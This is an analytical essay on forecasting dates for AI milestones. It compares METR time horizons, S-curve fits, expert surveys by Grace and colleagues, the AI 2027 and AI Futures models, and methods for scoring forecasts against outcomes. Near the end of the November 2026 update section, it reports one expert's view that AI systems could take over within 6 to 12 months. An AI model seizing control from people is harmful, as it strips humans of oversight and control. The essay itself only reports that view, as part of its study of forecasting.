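The check compared the index with scores on tests that people and AI models had already taken. It didn't test whether the 18-month rate continues, so it doesn't show that the intervals for dates are also too wide. The developers suggest fitting the index to older data and comparing its forecasts with later releases, which would be a backtest.

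### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

All the forecasts so far assume that progress has no ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off.

They fitted the curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting AI systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. A curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, after which growth slows. The fitted inflection point was June 6, 2025. Two months later, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling is at most about five hours.

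The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This is weak evidence for the S-curve because the errors are in minutes, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the last few systems. A 10% error adds about 190 to the sum of squared errors for GPT-5 but only 0.16 for GPT-4. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curve only on the data they had fitted it to.

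METR rejected S-curves because the early part of one looks like an exponential. Suppose two S-curves start out along the same exponential, but one has a ceiling of 100 hours and the other a ceiling of 1,000 hours. When the exponential reaches 5 hours, the curves are at 4.8 and 5.0 hours, a difference that no current test can detect.

Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation for a plateau. In their other model, the time horizon depends on the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They estimated inflection points of November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. The modeled time horizon stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

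METR's later measurements allow a comparison. The exponential forecasts in the table start from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4.9 hours in November 2025:

| Forecast | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | at most about 5 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 196 days | about 18 hours |
| Two S-curves | at most about 22 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 131 days | about 34 hours |
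| Reported result | about 40 hours |

The figure for two S-curves is generous. The slower exponential reaches about 11 hours in July 2026, and the horizon can only roughly double after that, because reasoning was already about halfway to its ceiling.

The single S-curve failed almost immediately. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Metavert, the figure was about 14.5 hours at first, and METR corrected it to about 12 hours in March. Even the lower end of the interval for that system, 5.3 hours, is above the curve's plateau at 5 hours. The model with two S-curves still agreed with the exponential in May, so the measurements up to then could not test it, but the November result is well above its ceiling. METR has changed its tasks since Ge and colleagues used the data, and such a change can stretch the scale, but the stretch that Costa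 found between the two earlier versions is much too small to turn a plateau at 5 hours into a horizon of 40 hours.

The slower exponential also underestimated progress. Cotra's January forecast shows how hard it was to choose a rate at the time. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because recent doublings might have been faster, and put the 80th percentile at about 40 hours.

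The mathematical argument for the plateau also conflicts with METR's data, in which doubling times have become shorter. Ge and colleagues analyze a simplified model in which several technologies follow S-curves and their effects multiply, so growth slows each time one of them matures. With three equally steep S-curves, the growth rate falls to two-thirds of its initial value, then one-third, then almost zero.

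A later technology can restore or speed up growth, as reasoning did. The forecast then depends on when the next breakthrough comes, which Ge and colleagues accept they cannot determine from their data. The failed forecasts show that the plateau did not arrive in 2026, but a higher ceiling is still possible, because the data would look nearly exponential until the horizon came close to it.

### When the rate itself changes

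Growth could instead become faster than exponential because AI speeds up AI research. The main evidence is the doubled pace at Anthropic reported in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the figure compares the pace of progress on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index in the year to October 2026 with that in the previous 12 months. Outsiders can't check METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

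Progress among public models has not doubled. On Epoch AI's index, the record rose by 12.5 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is about 0.53 units on the scale of Ho and colleagues, or 0.63 units a year, only slightly above the trend of 0.55. Even so, a doubling from June 2026 onward would have a large effect on the hypothetical benchmark, which is then 0.82 units away:

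| Rate from June 2026 | Crossing date |
|---|---|
| 0.55 units a year | December 2027 |
| 1.3 times as fast | August 2027 |
| Twice as fast | March 2027 |
| Three times as fast | December 2026 |

The original interval, August 2027 to August 2028, excludes the last two dates. It reflects only the uncertainty in estimating a constant rate from past data, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the rate changes.

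A doubled rate might not stay constant either. Cotra starts from the fact that capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Improving algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

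Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find, and companies can't hire people fast enough to compensate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing to hold progress at twice the old rate. A constant doubled rate is the easiest to extrapolate, but it requires that contribution to grow at almost exactly the pace needed to offset the rising difficulty. Progress falls back toward the old rate if the contribution grows more slowly, and accelerates further if it grows faster, as Lifland and colleagues assume in forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027.

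The methods make different assumptions about future progress, and their intervals leave out different errors:

| Method | Assumption about future progress | Main errors left out |
|---|---|---|
| Trend on the capabilities index | Constant number of units a year | Difficulty of the target benchmark, choice of scale, change in the rate |
| METR's time horizon | Constant doubling time | Systematic errors in human times, difference between test tasks and real work, change in the rate |
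| BRIDGE | Constant doubling time | Errors in METR's human times, difficulty of tasks no AI model has solved, change in the rate |
| Four-skill index | Rate of a recent 18-month period continues | The other solution that fits the scores equally well, change in the rate |
| S-curves | Growth slows to a ceiling | Date and size of the next breakthrough |

These errors are correlated across methods because the methods share data. BRIDGE uses METR's human times, and Ge and colleagues fitted their curves to METR's results. The four-skill index shares many benchmarks with Epoch AI's. If several methods give the same year for a milestone, a forecaster should not narrow the interval as if each were an independent measurement, because a fault in the shared data would move all the dates in the same direction.

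## Dates from expert judgement and estimated gaps

Some milestones, such as an AI that outperforms people at every task, can't be placed on a benchmark scale. To date them, forecasters either ask experts for a year or split the remaining progress into steps and estimate how long each will take.

### The surveys of AI researchers

The best-known expert dates come from surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. The first, in 2016, received responses from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The third, in October 2023, covered six venues and received responses from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

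The 2016 list had 32 tasks, from playing Angry Birds to proving publishable theorems, and the 2023 list added seven. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-funded labs could manage it within a year if it chose to. In 2023 each respondent gave dates for four tasks, so each task got about 250 estimates. Each estimate has three points, such as the years by which the respondent sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the task will be feasible. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves, so the width of the average curve reflects both disagreement between people and each person's own uncertainty.

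The surveys also included two broader milestones:

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people: 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| The same: 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply: 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| The same: 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

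The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years in the next survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Dates for single tasks moved much less between the last two surveys. Of the 32 tasks included in both, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Researchers had mostly changed their estimates of the time between AI doing the near-term tasks and AI doing every task.

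The same distance had grown in an earlier survey. In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The group's date for machines that can do every task moved from 2062 to 2076, while its dates for several near-term milestones moved earlier. The panel was small, and the 14-year shift was not statistically significant.

### How wording moves the dates

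Half of the 2023 respondents named years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. Both wordings measure the same probability curve, but the median wait for machines that do every task better than people was 17 years with fixed probabilities and 34 years with fixed years. Nobody knows which wording gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

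The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still. Respondents put the date when machines can do every job 69 years after the date when they can do every task better than people, even though jobs are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had to date four specific jobs first, which may have made automating every job seem harder. Some may also have pictured companies adopting the machines, although the question told them not to.

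Wording cannot explain the 13-year shift after 2022, because both surveys used the same mix of wordings. But the year 2047 depends heavily on that mix. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that definitions explain only part of the disagreement about dates. People with similar training looking at the same data still often reach very different conclusions.

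### Agreement on order and agreement on dates

The 2016 survey allows a direct comparison, because Grace and colleagues broke down the dates for jobs by the region where respondents had been undergraduates. These are the median waits in years from 2016:

| Fully automatable | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
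| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 |
| All occupations | 130.8 | 168.6 | 104.2 |

The European and North American orders are identical. The Asian order swaps truck drivers with salespeople, whose dates are only 0.2 years apart, and puts all occupations before AI researchers. The second swap must reflect noise or confusion about the question, because AI research is itself an occupation. The rank correlation between the Asian order and the other two is still 0.8. The dates agree much less, with North Americans expecting to wait twice as long as Asians for automated salespeople and 1.5 times as long as Europeans for automated AI researchers.

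These are group averages, which hide disagreement between individuals about the order. The order also changed over time:

| Task | 2016 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2031 | 2035 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | by 2033 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | by 2033 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2059 | 2045 |

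In 2016 experts put the virtual world milestone 18 years before the bestseller, but by 2023 they put the bestseller first. Some of this change may be noise, because only 27 people dated the bestseller in 2016, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a 20-year swing. Experts may agree on an order at one time and later change it together.

### From a saturated benchmark to a superhuman coder

A forecaster can estimate the gaps between milestones instead of their dates. The best-known example is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), one of the forecasts behind the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Jurkovic published it in April 2025 with help from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. They forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. With 5% of its computing budget, a company could run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers, each doing coding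 tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

One of their methods, called benchmarks and gaps, works as follows:

1. Predict when AI will saturate RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks such as speeding up training code. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks and set the bar at a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human could reach in eight hours per task. The best AI system was then at about 0.6, and an S-curve fitted to past records reached 1.5 in 2026.
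2. List what an AI that saturates RE-Bench would still lack, and turn each item into a milestone that includes all the earlier ones.
3. Estimate each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace, with an 80% interval.
4. Draw a random length for every gap, many times over, and add them up. The draws are positively correlated, because if one skill proves hard to build, the others probably will too.
5. Shorten the total to allow for AI speeding up AI research, adjust for slower growth in computing power and staff after about 2028, and subtract the few months by which companies' internal models are ahead of public ones.

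The medians for the gaps, in months, were:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
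| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

All the forecasters used the same milestones in the same order, but one forecaster's total was more than twice another's. The resulting median dates for a superhuman coder were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland's 80% interval ran from December 2025 to beyond 2050. After allowing for factors outside the model, the three medians became 2030, 2028 and 2033.

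Lifland and Jurkovic had better data for month-long tasks and for cost and speed than for the other gaps, which they estimated much less rigorously. For large codebases, Lifland guessed that the step was like a fourfold increase in the amount of code, or two doublings, which would take six months at three months each. He halved this to three months because the AI wouldn't have to improve at anything else in the meantime, then multiplied and divided by six to get an interval of 0.5 to 18 months. Jurkovic gave the same reasoning and the same numbers, so his estimate doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, the forecast's developers say that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they consider unavoidable with so little evidence.

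### Adding up uncertain gaps

Suppose four gaps each have a median of 6 months and an 80% interval of 2 to 18 months. The medians add up to 24 months, but the median of the total is usually higher.

The interval is lopsided, since a gap can easily run 12 months over its median but can never come in more than 6 months under. With a lognormal distribution, the kind Lifland and Jurkovic used for most of their gaps, the mean length is 8.7 months. If the gaps are independent, the calculation goes as follows:

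1. The mean of the total is 4 × 8.7, or about 35 months.
2. Each gap has a standard deviation of about 9 months. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total has a standard deviation of 9 × √4, or 18 months.
3. A lognormal distribution with this mean and standard deviation approximates the total well. Its median is about 31 months and its 80% interval is about 16 to 58 months.

The median exceeds 24 months because one long gap can delay the whole chain. The chance that at least one of the four gaps lasts more than 18 months is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), and the other gaps can't be short enough to make up for it.

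If the gaps are perfectly correlated, they are all short or all long. The total is then four times one gap, with a median of 24 months and an 80% interval of 8 to 72 months. Correlation makes the median earlier and the interval wider. It matters most for early dates, since the chance of closing all four gaps within a year is 21% if they are perfectly correlated and less than 3% if they are independent.

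A forecaster can also change the estimate just by dividing the work differently. If a single gap with a median of 24 months and an interval of 8 to 72 months is split into four independent gaps with the same relative uncertainty, the median of the total moves later and its interval narrows to 16 to 58 months. Undated layers narrowed the dates in archaeological models in much the same way.

### Milestones that arrive together or out of order

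Adding the gaps assumes that work on each gap starts only when the previous one closes, but companies can work on several skills at once. If the four skills in the example all start today and develop independently, the last milestone arrives when the slowest skill does. The median wait is then 14 months instead of 31, with an 80% interval of 7 to 32 months. If one advance delivers all four skills, the median is 6 months.

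Lifland and Jurkovic used their judgement to try to allow for overlap. Lifland, for example, assumed that an AI able to handle massive coding projects would already have closed 50–90% of the gap in working without feedback. But a lognormal gap is never zero, so the model can't represent a release that crosses several milestones at once.

Their milestones also can't be reached out of order, because each includes all the earlier ones. An AI might learn to manage several interacting projects before it can handle vague instructions, but it would not reach the project milestone until it could do both. The definitions therefore hide early progress on later skills.

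Separately defined tasks can be achieved in a different order from the one forecast. The 2016 respondents expected AI to fold laundry by about 2022 and write good high school essays by about 2026, but AI managed the essays first. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the task expected last of all 39 was solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 2050. The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November 2026, 24 years earlier than that. The survey's version of the task allows no human help beyond the list of problems, so the proof may not meet it exactly. Still, any of the other 38 tasks that AI can't yet do will come after the one researchers expected last. Wiring a new house, expected in 2040, is a likely example.

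The 2023 respondents also named occupations they thought would be among the last that machines could fully take over. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common answer, ahead of science and health care. In 2016, all three regional groups had put the automation of surgeons decades before that of AI researchers. If AI researchers are automated first, progress on everything after them may speed up, so a mistake about the order could also make the later dates wrong.

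### How AI research shortens later gaps

Suppose each of the four gaps would take 6 months at the old pace, but AI raises the pace to 1.5 times the old one after the first gap, twice after the second and three times after the third. The gaps then take 6, 4, 3 and 2 months, a total of 15. Adding work that would take 6 months at the old pace delays the end by 6 months if it falls in the first gap, but by only 2 if it falls in the last. The final date therefore depends most on the estimates for the early gaps and on the assumed speed-up.

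The AI 2027 forecast applied the speed-up to algorithms, which Lifland and Jurkovic counted as half of progress in 2024. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast. The multiplier was meant to rise slowly at first, with most of the increase near the end. In an example that starts at 1.1, it should have been 1.87 halfway to the superhuman coder, but a bug in the code made it 3.06.

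If algorithms and computing power each count for half and nothing else changes, 60 months of work at the 2024 pace takes 39 months with the intended formula and 31 months with the bug. In December 2025 the developers reported that the bug had shifted the model's median by about nine months.

They had already made a larger correction in May 2025, when Lifland revised the model after feedback from Peter Johnson and its median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The biggest single change, which accounted for eight months of the shift, was a better treatment of diminishing returns, since each further advance in software takes more research than the last. Lifland accepted that the dates were noticeably later but kept a substantial probability on 2027. The original interval was wide enough to contain both corrections, which is better evidence for its width than for its median.

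### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the old model with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point. The new target was Automated Coder. The outline from the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025) gives the later stages as the automation of research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run, and then an intelligence explosion.

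The model estimated how much effective compute (training compute combined with algorithmic efficiency) Automated Coder needs, rather than using a chain of gaps. At first it based this estimate on METR's time horizons. In the April 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New measurements from METR explain part of the shift. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% time horizon required for Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project. With his estimated doubling time of four months, this judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

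By August the team preferred to measure coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland and colleagues assume that uplift minus 1, the part due to AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026 and at 20 when Automated Coder arrives, and estimated that the part due to AI doubles every five months. That part must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts Automated Coder in May 2028.

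The starting value is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4, which may be an overestimate. With the other inputs unchanged, a starting value of 1.2 gives a date of about May 2029, and a value of 4 gives about September 2027.

A third version of the model uses AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The three forecasters still differed widely when they weighed the evidence for themselves:

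| Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They work together, share a model and use the same definition. Their early dates are within five months of one another, but the dates for 90% are up to 40 years apart. Most of the disagreement is about how long things could take if the recent trend breaks.

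### The November 2026 update

Three months later the whole team expected Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone than Automated Coder, in 2027. The main reason was METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are.

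Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the old rate. That is close to what METR's central numbers imply, since METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. If the true factor is 1.1, AI adds only 0.08, and the observed pace would be consistent with the old model.

The team then dated Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
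|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labor uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simplified model, if AI research can accelerate through software alone | 2027 |
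| AI Futures Model, keeping only histories with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates agree well, but most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's analysis of that data. If the company's internal index overstates the acceleration, or its employees overrate AI's help, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

The last method also relies on histories from a part of the model that its developers had thought unlikely, since the team's most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up this large a probability of less than 4%. These histories are a good guide if the model is right and the true settings are merely unusual, but not if the model's structure is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss but reached no firm conclusion. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors, though they doubted that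 these would change the main result.

In the December 2025 revision, the team pushed its date for full coding automation back by years. The largest single reason was that it expected less help from AI before then. If METR's estimate is right, that help arrived earlier than the team expected. Reactions to METR's report varied widely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up of responses, lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as now expecting superintelligence by 2030 and gives the many skeptics their own section. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thought that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

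## Checking dated forecasts against what happened

Nobody can yet score forecasters' dates for Automated Coder, but comparing their many shorter-range predictions about AI with the outcomes shows how far to trust intervals made in similar ways.

### Scoring a date

The simplest test is interval coverage, which counts how often the stated intervals contain the true date. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% intervals for ten milestones, and five of the true dates fall outside them. If the errors are independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss two on average, and would miss five or more only about 3% of the time. Four or more misses would happen 12% of the time, so ten milestones are enough to detect only severe overconfidence.

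The probability integral transform shows whether milestones came early or late, which coverage doesn't. For each milestone, it is the probability the forecaster gave to arrival by the date AI actually reached it. If the forecaster gave a 10% chance of arrival by January 2027 and AI reaches the milestone that month, the value is 0.1. A calibrated forecaster's values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

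Suppose five milestones have values of 0.04, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.38. Four of the five lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so the 80% intervals contained 80% of the outcomes. But all five milestones came before the forecaster's median date. If the forecasts are calibrated and the errors independent, the chance of that is 1 in 32. Values that bunch near 1 mean that the forecast dates were too early. Values that bunch at both ends mean that the intervals were too narrow, and values that bunch in the middle mean that they were too wide, as happened with the four-skill index's predicted scores.

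A forecaster can pass both tests with intervals too wide to be useful. A proper scoring rule also rewards precision, and forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Without the squaring, the expected penalties would be 0.42 and 0.30, so exaggerating would give a lower penalty.

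To score a date, calculate the Brier score at the end of each year and add up the results. (With ever shorter steps, the sum becomes the continuous ranked probability score.) Here are two invented forecasts for one milestone:

| | By end of 2026 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 | Penalty if it arrives in 2027 | Penalty if it arrives in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident forecast | 10% | 80% | 95% | 100% | 0.05 | 1.55 |
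| Cautious forecast | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The confident forecaster does much better if the milestone arrives in 2027 and much worse if it arrives two years later.

### Milestones that are still open

A forecaster who scores only the milestones that AI has already reached will make even perfect forecasts look too late. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that each of 100 milestones is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. The median forecast is five years, and the 80% interval runs from the end of year 1 to the end of year 9. After three years, about 30 milestones have arrived, on average 3.5 years before the median. About ten of those arrived in the first year, before the interval began, so the interval covers 67% of the arrivals instead of 80%.

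The same problem affects a test of AI models as forecasters. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models to date scientific advances, using 2,755 questions. For advances that came after a model's training data ended, the predicted dates were on average 5 to 36 months too late, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 predicted one finding about opioid drugs for November 2029, but it came out in December 2025.

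Every advance in the set had appeared by March 2026, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would look late on these questions, though the models may also be too cautious. In a set like this, a model can score well on dates by naming early ones, whether or not it understands the science. LLaMA 3.3 had the best score for dates and the worst for choosing how each advance would come about.

To avoid the bias, forecasters should score every milestone on the original list. They can add up the probabilities they gave for arrival by today and compare the total with the number of arrivals. In the example, 100 milestones with a 30% chance each give an expected total of 30, which matches the number that arrived. The Brier score also works at any past date, because the outcome for a milestone still open on that date counts as 0. For the probability integral transform, forecasters know only that an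 open milestone's value is higher than the probability they gave for arrival by today.

This count changes how one recent scorecard looks. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, scored ten predictions from January about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. Five had a probability of about 80% and five about 20%. This was their status on August 13:

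| Category | Task given about 80% | Status | Task given about 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player after 50 hours of Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
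| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

Planned Obsolescence judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than predicted. The number of completed tasks can't confirm this. If a task's chance of being completed was the same every month, the January probabilities imply about 3.8 completed tasks by August 13, and 40% faster progress implies about 4.6. AI had clearly completed two, or four if the visual novel and the mathematics paper count. The case for faster progress therefore depends on how decisively AI succeeded in mathematics and how close it seemed to completing the remaining tasks.

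### When ten milestones amount to one test

A single cause, such as the arrival of reasoning models, can bring many milestones forward at once. Suppose n forecast errors have the same variance, and every pair of them has a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as uncertain as the average of this many independent errors:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten errors with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to 10 ÷ 7.3, or about 1.4, independent errors. Adding milestones hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would equal only 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, independent ones.

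Correlation also changes how many misses a calibrated forecaster should expect. The table assumes bell-shaped errors with one shared cause:

| Misses among ten 80% intervals | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 38% |
| Five or more | 3% | 16% |
| Eight or more | 0.008% | 6% |

Both columns average two misses. When errors are correlated, more than 80% of the forecaster's intervals usually contain the outcome, but occasionally far fewer do. If an unforeseen acceleration moves every date by 2.1 standard deviations, about 93% of the intervals miss. A long run of successes before the acceleration would have been poor evidence that the intervals were wide enough.

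A tournament held in 2022 shows how much this matters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, its 169 participants answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which now have known answers. Four of those concerned AI, and the table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
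|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probability for all four would be about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' about 1 in 500. If one cause decided all four, the joint probability could be as high as 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters clearly underestimated language models, but the four results are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

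The same people expected too much of climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the mistake. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favor such rules. So the result is a reason to compare AI forecasts with a simple trend, but not to assume that AI trends will continue.

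### Benchmark forecasts for the end of 2025

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six ways of predicting benchmark scores. Two predicted the score directly from release date or training compute, using an S-curve. The other four first predicted a general measure of capability, then converted it into a score. That measure was either the first principal component of other benchmark scores or a model's Elo rating, a chess-style rating based on which of two answers users prefer.

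Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date and divided them into four groups. For each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups and predicted that group's scores. Over six benchmarks, the most accurate method used release date to predict the main component, then used that component to predict scores. Its typical error for the leading models was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.5 when the Elo rating was used in place of the main component. They chose the Elo method for their forecasts because nearly all leading models had a rating.

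In February 2025 they used it to forecast three tests of AI agents. About the same time, the AI Digest website asked its readers to forecast five benchmarks, including the same three. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the 421 respondents' median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, January 2026 | Survey median, end of 2025 | Best result by end of 2025 |
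|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | – | 40% | 40.7% |

Except on RE-Bench, the curve and the crowd gave similar forecasts. Both were too high on SWE-bench Verified and much too low on Cybench, so their agreement was weak evidence that either was right. Both were probably based on the same recent scores and the same assumption that scores would keep rising.

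The RE-Bench comparison is less fair to Pimpale and colleagues. Their forecast used results from agents that METR had made little effort to optimize, and the final score covers only five of the seven tasks. Optimizing an agent can matter more than a year of progress. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the researchers' simple software and 62% with the best public software for the same model.

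Pimpale and colleagues also gave crossing dates:

| Milestone | Central date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| A score of 1 on RE-Bench, the human expert baseline | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

AI passed the RE-Bench mark by the end of 2025, about a year before the forecast's central date. That is inside the forecast interval, but the interval spans almost eight years, so this is only weak evidence that the forecast was good. The intervals came from refitting the curves to 10,000 random resamples of the data, so they account for the small number of models but not for a change in the pace of progress. The backtests couldn't make up for this omission, because some covered only two months. Pimpale and colleagues warned that reasoning models might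 lead to faster progress than they forecast.

Some forecasts that looked further ahead did much worse. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had been unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last and often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Three outcomes fell within Todd's intervals, and the other two forecasts predicted far slower progress than occurred.

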